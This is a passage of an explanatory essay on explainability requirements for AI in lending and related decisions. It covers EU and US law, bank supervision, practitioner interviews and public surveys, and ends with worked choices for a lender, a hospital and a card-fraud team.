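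The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people contest a fully automated decision and give their own view of it. The Court reasoned that they can't do either properly without knowing why the decision was made. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation, but left that for the Vienna court to decide.

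The ruling largely settles the argument that began in 2016 over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. A lender couldn't comply by publishing its network's ten million weights. A three-row scorecard might well be acceptable if the applicant also gets the facts the lender used, because she could then calculate her own score. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible explanation that misdescribes how the model works, though the Court didn't say how closely an explanation has to match the model.

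Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this argument must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores CK would have needed to check her own. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket rule is incompatible with the GDPR. US courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. For example, they let the owner of COMPAS, a tool for predicting arrests, keep it secret where there was a separate rationale for the decision (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*).

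### Three European rights

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid it by buying scores from an agency and making the final decision itself. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency must then follow the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan.

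EU law now contains two more rights to an explanation, and each has a different trigger:

| Right | What triggers it | What the person can ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic and consequences, a person's involvement, and a chance to contest the decision |
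| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a person's involvement, and a review of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision that uses the output of a listed high-risk AI system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

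Suppose the lender's network automatically approves or refuses applicants in clear cases and sends the rest to a loan officer. If the network refuses an applicant, she can ask for an explanation under both the GDPR and the credit directive. If the officer refuses her, she can still ask under the directive, because the network was involved. Whether she can also ask under the GDPR depends on how heavily the officer relied on the network's score.

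The directive's rules have applied only since 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), so courts have had little time to interpret them. Górski points out that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, which makes GDPR rulings a useful guide. Some national courts had read the GDPR narrowly. An Amsterdam appeal court, for example, required a company to disclose only the weights its model used across all cases. Those weights can mislead an individual. Income might account for half of the model's weight in general even if a poor credit history decided her case. The Court of Justice has since held that the explanation must cover the result as well as the mechanism.

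Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. It could help a job applicant whom a manager rejects after looking at an AI system's ranking, because the GDPR right may not apply if the manager really made the decision.

### What the AI Act requires now

It is unclear whether anyone can use the AI Act's *Article 86* yet. It was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including the ones that define which systems are high-risk, but it didn't mention Article 86. So the right seems to have taken effect before the definition it depends on.

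The law firm Cooley lists which duties companies already have and which they don't:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2025 (with some additions in December 2026) |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring | December 2027 |
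| Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2028 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. When the rules take effect in December 2027, they won't cover a system already in use unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A lender that wants to use an opaque model therefore has a reason to introduce it early and then leave its design alone.

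Once they apply, the high-risk rules will require evidence of performance as well as transparency. The 2026 regulation lists the risks they address, including poor accuracy and robustness, unpredictable behavior, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. A lender couldn't offer excellent test results in place of transparency, or the reverse. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* tries to make the transparency duties more concrete. For this 2026 paper, a legal expert sorted the Act's provisions into requirements, which the researchers translated into three properties of explanations: faithfulness, robustness and complexity.

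### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, telling an applicant that her score was too low isn't enough.

In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interpreted this to mean that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complex to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew those circulars on 12 May 2025. The duty is in the statute, so the withdrawal didn't change it. From 1 January 2027, a new Colorado law will also require companies to explain other consequential decisions.

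The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the facts on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. The choice can matter a lot. Take the applicant who got 50 points on the lender's first scorecard, ten short of the pass mark. The averages here are invented:

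| Fact about the applicant | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments | 25 | 37 | 32 |
| Share of available credit in use | 20 | 17 | 22 |
| Average age of accounts | 5 | 9 | 17 |

Her main problem is the late payment when she is compared with people who just passed, and the age of her accounts when she is compared with all applicants. Each puts her 12 points behind the comparison group. Both answers are correct, and the lender may give either.

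The first method would also leave credit use off the list, because she scored better on it than the people who barely passed. But if she cut her use below 30%, she would have 65 points and get the loan. Paying down a balance may be her quickest way to qualify, and a notice that meets the legal standard might not include it.

For a scorecard, comparing an applicant with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP, so a lender could use SHAP to produce a similar list of reasons for its network's decisions. But the Court of Justice suggested telling CK what would reverse the decision, and SHAP scores don't reliably show that. The same explanation could therefore be adequate in one country but not in another.

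### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors want to know whether a bank understands its own models, separately from why it refused a particular applicant. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the risk of relying on faulty models. They asked banks to have qualified people who hadn't built a model challenge its assumptions, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Monitoring and comparison work just as well for an opaque model, but its assumptions are much harder to challenge because nobody wrote most of them down.

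The European Central Bank deals with this more directly. With its permission, large banks in the euro area can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need in case loans go bad. In its guide to these models, revised in July 2025, the bank accepts machine learning but expects the models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The second condition could be hard for opaque models to meet in consumer lending, because additive models have nearly matched the best of them there.

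### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

An applicant who is refused a loan might accept that the lender is right about her and ask what she should change, or she might think the lender is wrong and want to prove it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that researchers have concentrated on helping people in the first situation and neglected those in the second. They prove that common explanation methods provide only weak grounds for overturning a decision.

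Suppose the lender refuses someone who earns $40,000 and tells her that it would have approved her at $40,100. She might reasonably object that $100 shouldn't matter. If she is right, the model must be wrong about one of the two incomes, but the mistake could be approving the higher one rather than refusing her. LIME has a similar limitation. If it indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances, the model has probably made a mistake about cases near hers, but not necessarily about her. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse a refusal on this evidence.

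Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could do more. The simplest is evidence of a factual error. If the late payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else, her correct scorecard total is 65 points, and the lender should approve her under its rule. She can't do this sum with a network, so Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to rerun the model with corrected facts.

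She could also bring up something the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the predictions make the best possible use of them. But they assume that the lender has the extra facts about everyone. Applicants who choose what to submit will mostly submit facts that help their case, and a lender that didn't allow for this could approve too many people.

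The most unusual proposal draws on the Rashomon set. The lender would train many models in the same way, changing only choices such as the random seed, and tell the applicant how many of them would refuse her. Suppose 70 out of 100 refuse and 30 approve. If refusal is the right decision given her data, 30% of the models are wrong about her, and if approval is right, 70% are. So:

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 30%

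This bound can never exceed 50%, so it can't show by itself that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. A low figure is only weak evidence that the refusal was right, because all 100 models could rely on the same shortcut and make the same mistake. The count is most useful as a warning. If 49 of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant who was refused, the refusal was partly luck, and the lender would struggle to defend it as a considered judgment.

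According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably entitles people to all this evidence, because the right to contest a decision means little without it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports part of their argument. The Court confirmed that people can check the data a company used about them, and telling someone how different data would have changed the result is close to letting them rerun the model. But the ruling does not oblige a lender to train 100 models. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that doing so would be a burden, and that access to the model could expose company secrets.

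An explanation that satisfies a court may not help the applicant. The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions, but it suggested a kind that can't show whether a decision was wrong. Involving a person doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that when a human has the final say, the applicant also needs to understand how that human used the model's recommendation.

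### Explaining the model or justifying the decision

Lawyers who study explanation methods are similarly critical. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared the demands of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It found that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that existing methods didn't fully provide them, especially faithfulness. According to SmarterArticles, a newer systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so.

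Górski thinks a refused borrower can't do much with a list of weights, and that a company that sends her one complies with the law in form only, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He wants lenders instead to justify refusals as judges justify their decisions, by setting out the relevant facts about the borrower, the rules that apply, and an argument that others can check. Judges can't simply write that an expert told them so, though nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains while they decided.

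This would produce much better letters, and a borrower could dispute the facts or the rules. But a lender could also write a convincing justification that had nothing to do with why its network refused her. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was easy to understand but apparently untrue. A higher court can overturn a judgment on appeal if the judge's written reasons don't support it, but a network will refuse the same applicant whether or not the reasons in the letter justify the refusal.

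This problem is smaller for a lender that uses a scorecard. The points it shows the applicant are the ones that decided her case, and it can defend each row of the scorecard with its repayment records. A lender that uses a network has to find its justification elsewhere, then check that the network's output would have changed if the stated reasons had been different.

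## How do practitioners choose when they cannot have everything?

The law rules out some models for a lender but leaves many open. Finance professionals who have had to choose say they first rule out any system that is inaccurate or that a regulator would reject, rather than simply trading accuracy against explanation. Adoption of the remaining systems then depends largely on whether colleagues can understand them.

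### What finance professionals put first

In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who build, use or oversee AI in finance. They asked each person to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain the order. They didn't average the rankings, because the sample was small and the reasons mattered more. A low rank could mislead, as when one participant ranked compliance last only because the prototype already restricted what information it could show.

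Participants treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites. One said that a client who got a wrong answer from a research tool would never use it again. Another, who certifies AI systems, said that a financial company wouldn't get approval for a system without explainability. Some of the demand for explanation was therefore counted as "compliance", so the ranking of "ease of understanding" alone understates how much explanation mattered.

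Two participants from the same bank said that European regulators don't allow black-box models such as neural networks to make decisions. The European Central Bank's guide is less strict and allows machine learning under certain conditions. Banks may therefore be ruling out some models that their supervisors would accept.

One developer's experience shows why ease of understanding matters. His team built an opaque model that picked customers for credit card offers using unusual data, such as how often they logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. He said the bank's card base grew by 40%, bringing in about $5 million in transactions, while the bank stayed within the risk it was willing to take. But when his team presented SHAP plots to business colleagues, "the business would not understand it", because they were used to regression coefficients. He had to translate the plots by hand,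 sorting the inputs by whether their effect on the score was rising, falling or more complicated.

The 40% figure comes from one participant's account, and it doesn't show that the bank needed an opaque model. Evite and colleagues give no default rates and no comparison with a readable model that used the same new data. The new data may have produced most of the gain. The $5 million also measures customers' spending rather than the bank's earnings.

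One of the other participants used a language model to translate SHAP scores into plain words. Another warned that such text may have little to do with the model's actual input, and said that someone has to keep checking it by hand.

Cost and speed usually ranked lower, but they could still make a project fail. Developers were happy to leave a job running overnight, while financial crime investigators had to clear cases within one to three days. One participant noted that finding counterfactual explanations of a large model takes a great deal of computation. A bank might therefore choose an explanation method for its running costs rather than its faithfulness.

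The sample was narrow. Ten of the 20 interviewees worked at commercial banks, four of them at the same one, and another five worked for companies that sell AI. Most were European, and 15 were men. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and referrals. People also tend to describe projects that went ahead, so the interviews may miss models that a company abandoned.

A much larger survey suggests that many banks would accept opaque models. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on the survey, in which FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft covered 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of these, 63% said they would use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. Only 19% of banks had real-time monitoring for drift, meaning changes in a model's data or performance, and 42% had no defined way to switch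 off a model that crossed a preset limit. SAS and Microsoft sell AI products to banks, so they benefit if banks worry about governance. If the figures are roughly right, though, many banks that are willing to use an opaque model lack the safeguards it needs.

### Who sees the explanations?

A company can use explanations of its model without showing them to the people the model affects. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations. In the organizations that used explanations, the readers were mostly engineers looking for faults. One company generated SHAP-style scores for lenders' credit models. Risk analysts used the scores to check that a model relied on the same facts a person would, and loan officers could see them too. The company hoped to show the scores to applicants eventually.

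The same company found that LIME's explanations often clashed with human intuition, while SHAP's matched it better. Choosing a method on that basis is risky, because a surprising explanation may be the faithful one. It may also reveal a shortcut in the model that a more intuitive explanation would hide.

Technical problems also kept explanations from reaching the public. A car insurer wanted to show customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation took too long, and it mostly picked out extreme cases that influenced everyone's premium rather than drivers like the customer. Another company avoided part of the problem in its system for detecting drowsy drivers. Deep networks recognized signs such as closed eyes and yawns, and a simple model combined them, so people could at least see which signs had counted.

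These interviews are old, and most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice. But a later study found similar problems. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 people at 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten found it hard to explain models to people without technical training. Nine mentioned a conflict between explainability and security or privacy, seven a conflict with accuracy, and six a conflict with computing resources or performance. One, who had worked on detecting car insurance fraud, worried that explaining in detail why a claim looked fraudulent would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection.

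In *A Requirements Engineering Perspective on Explainability Privacy Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, Vargas and Canedo (2026) asked eight professionals in a single group discussion about the conflict between explainability and privacy. The group thought it safer to describe how a model behaves overall than to explain individual decisions. That is often true, but an overall description doesn't tell a rejected loan applicant why she was rejected, and it can still expose information about past borrowers.

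The group also separated explanations that build trust from those that support accountability. A manager may trust a decision after hearing its logic in terms that suit the job, while an auditor needs a recorded reason that will still hold up months later. One participant complained that nobody has set a standard for how much explanation is enough, so teams make isolated decisions that they struggle to justify afterwards. A lender could avoid some of this by writing down, before it launches a model, who will get which explanation and why.

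### A readable model that Amsterdam abandoned

Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to try to predict which welfare applications needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, reported that it was an EBM, an additive model with readable curves. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, Smart Check would make clear which data had led to a flag. A flag didn't mean rejection, but it could lead investigators to demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

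The city found bias in early tests, revised the model, and then ran a pilot on live applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Pulitzer Center reports that the system was neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

A model with readable curves can still be unfair overall. Each curve may look reasonable by itself, but together the curves can flag one group more often because the inputs are correlated. The city tried its revised model on real applications and learned that the revision hadn't worked, so a lender with a readable model needs a pilot too.

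### What does the public want?

People whom these decisions might affect often prefer accuracy to explanation, but their preference depends on the decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries with 36 members in total. Each jury spent five days hearing experts and debating. Jurors then voted to choose among a fully explained system that was less accurate than human experts, a partly explained one that matched them, and an unexplained deep network that outperformed them.

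| Decision | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, medium accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the kidney transplant case, one group of jurors reasoned that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors thought explanations were more useful when people could act on them. A rejected job applicant could work on a weakness, and an offender could learn what to address in rehabilitation. Jurors also didn't think a job necessarily had one best candidate, so they considered accuracy less important in hiring.

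Doctors may feel differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but they didn't have to give up any accuracy for it.

The researchers chose accuracy levels that made the options clearly different, and the jurors had to accept them. The medical sessions also heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker, while the other sessions heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts but not from job applicants or defendants. The juries didn't consider lending. Lending resembles hiring in that a person who is refused can act on the reasons, but on consumer credit data the explainable option would be nearly as accurate as the opaque one.

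*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found a milder preference for accuracy in studies of 2,475 people in the US and Britain. When people rated explanations without weighing them against accuracy, they thought explanations were important, especially for high-stakes decisions and decisions about scarce resources. But when they had to choose between the two on a sliding scale, they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so for those same decisions.

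The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. That is surprisingly close, because one end of the scale was a perfectly explained system with no accuracy. The instructions also described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about other trade-offs. Each person considered one type of decision and half of the trade-offs, so about 100 people answered each question. Privacy here means a company employee can't find out whether a person's sensitive record was in the training data, and security means nobody can manipulate the system.

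| Share who preferred | Prison sentences | Mortgages | Health insurance | Hiring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy over fairness | 80% | 75% | 78% | 68% |
| Accuracy over security | 60% | 74% | 68% | 72% |
| Security over fairness | 60% | 67% | 55% | 49% |
| Privacy over fairness | 37% | 60% | 54% | 24% |
| Privacy over security | 51% | 67% | 52% | 43% |

Participants preferred accuracy every time, but the way the options were described favored it. To get a system with no bias, they had to accept "highly incorrect" answers, and the example of bias was a harmless-sounding preference for brunettes. The results for privacy varied much more. Some participants saw little harm in revealing a criminal record because they thought an employer ought to know about it anyway.

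Survey respondents didn't have to choose between privacy and accuracy, and explainability wasn't an option, so a lender can't use the results to rank all its priorities. The survey found that 73% considered it acceptable for an employee to assess mortgage applicants, compared with 46% for an automated system. Participants said a person could make allowances for someone with a short credit history, such as a recent immigrant. One worried that not knowing the reason for an automated assessment would make it harder to appeal.

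### Five questions, three answers

No single ranking fits all of these decisions, but the same few facts keep coming up when people explain their choices. Here they are for a lender, a hospital that screens for breast cancer and a bank's card fraud team, with invented costs:

| | Lender | Hospital | Fraud team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must be able to contest a decision? | Refused applicants | Doctors, and patients through them | Customers whose payments or accounts the bank blocks |
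| How fast do conditions change? | Over months or years | Suddenly, with a new scanner or software version | Within days |
| How sensitive are the data? | Very: debts and missed payments | Very, but the supplier trained the model elsewhere | Very: everyday purchases |
| Who might attack? | Some brokers and applicants | Few people have a reason to | Fraudsters, constantly |
| What does an error cost? | $5,000 for a bad loan; $500 and a harmed applicant for a wrong refusal | A late diagnosis, or needless tests and worry | $500 for a missed fraud; $5 for wrongly holding a payment; $2,000 for wrongly closing an account |

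### The lender

The lender should use an EBM with only a few curves, or a scorecard if that does about as well on its own loans. Applicants it refuses need reasons they can check, and the lender would probably lose little accuracy. It should compare the models on the most recent year's loans rather than on a random sample of old ones.

With each refusal, the lender should send the facts it used and the points for each, so that the applicant can spot mistakes. It should verify any fact that can reverse a decision on its own. To protect past borrowers, it should ensure that no part of a curve is based on only a few of them. It should also approve a small random sample of the people the model would refuse, to estimate how often the model refuses people wrongly.

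The case for an opaque model gets stronger if a network that reads monthly transactions still performs much better than the EBM after analysts have turned those transactions into readable facts. Even then, the lender could let the network approve people but not refuse them by itself. Suppose the EBM refuses 20,000 of 100,000 applicants, and the network would approve 2,000 of the people refused. If 5% of the 2,000 default, the lender earns $950,000 from the good loans and loses $500,000 on the bad ones, a net gain of $450,000.

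Under this rule an applicant needs to pass only one of the models. If the EBM shows that one fewer late payment would let her pass, that change would get her the loan, whatever the network's output. The lender still couldn't tell her why the network hadn't approved her, and it would have to check that the network wasn't mostly helping one group. The rule also gives up any advantage the network has in spotting bad loans that the EBM approves, because the lender could use that advantage only by refusing people for reasons it can't properly explain.

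### The hospital

The hospital should use a deep network, provided a trial has tested the software on patients like its own. A scorecard can't work on pixels, and the Swedish trial supports using unexplained software as part of a screening procedure. A doctor who doubts the result can read the mammogram herself, so she needs time and training more than an explanation of how the network reached it. Heat maps are too poor at revealing errors to serve as a safeguard.

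Before relying on the network, the hospital should run it for a while without letting it affect anyone's care. Screening 10,000 women would be plenty for setting the score at which the network flags a mammogram. If it flags 10% of the mammograms, the standard error of that rate is only 0.3 percentage points. But if about 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, the run will include only about 60 cancers. If the network finds 48 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their results would have about 600 cancers and could narrow that range to about 77% to 83%.

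The hospital should repeat the run after any change of scanner or software version. Radiologists should record their own reading before they see the network's, and read a random sample of the mammograms it scores as safe. The hospital also has to follow up its patients to count interval cancers.

The choice would change if the input were a table. Doctors understand the inputs to a sepsis model, for example, and could question the model if they could read it. The hospital should also hold off on using the network if nobody has tested it on comparable patients, or if the hospital has no staff to follow up the results.

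### The fraud team

The fraud team needs a model that it can replace quickly, and it has good reason to keep the details secret. If fraudsters find a trick that earns them $20,000 a day at a random point between updates, and the next update stops it, a team that retrains every 90 days will lose $900,000 on average, and a team that retrains weekly will lose $70,000. An opaque model such as boosted trees suits this work, along with a short list of handwritten rules that the team can change the same day.

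How much explanation a customer needs depends on what the bank does to her. Let p be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss from missing a fraud, and C the cost of acting against an honest customer. Acting is worthwhile when p · L > (1 − p) · C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

With the costs in the table, the bank should hold a payment when the chance of fraud is above 5/505, or about 1%. Almost all the payments just above that threshold are legitimate, so holding them is acceptable only if a customer can release her payment in a minute by confirming it on her phone, in which case she hardly needs an explanation. The bank should close an account only when the chance of fraud is above 2,000/2,500, or 80%. A person should make that decision, based on evidence that would be convincing without the model's score, and the customer should be able to respond to that evidence.

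The team should hide the scores from customers, limit repeated attempts and keep spare models ready. Investigators can use SHAP scores as leads if they confirm them. Adversarial training may make the model leak more about past customers, so the team should restrict who can query it. The model also needs daily monitoring and a limit at which staff switch it off. A bank without these safeguards should use a simpler system that its staff can check by hand.

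Welfare fraud detection calls for a different choice. An applicant can't apply to another city instead, and a false alarm can bring an investigator to her door. If a wrongful investigation does $2,000 of harm and a justified one saves $3,000, then by the formula the city should investigate only when the chance of fraud is above 40%. Tactics also probably change more slowly than in card fraud, so the city has less to gain from secrecy and frequent retraining. If the city uses a model at all, it should use a readable one and be prepared to drop it after a pilot, as Amsterdam did.
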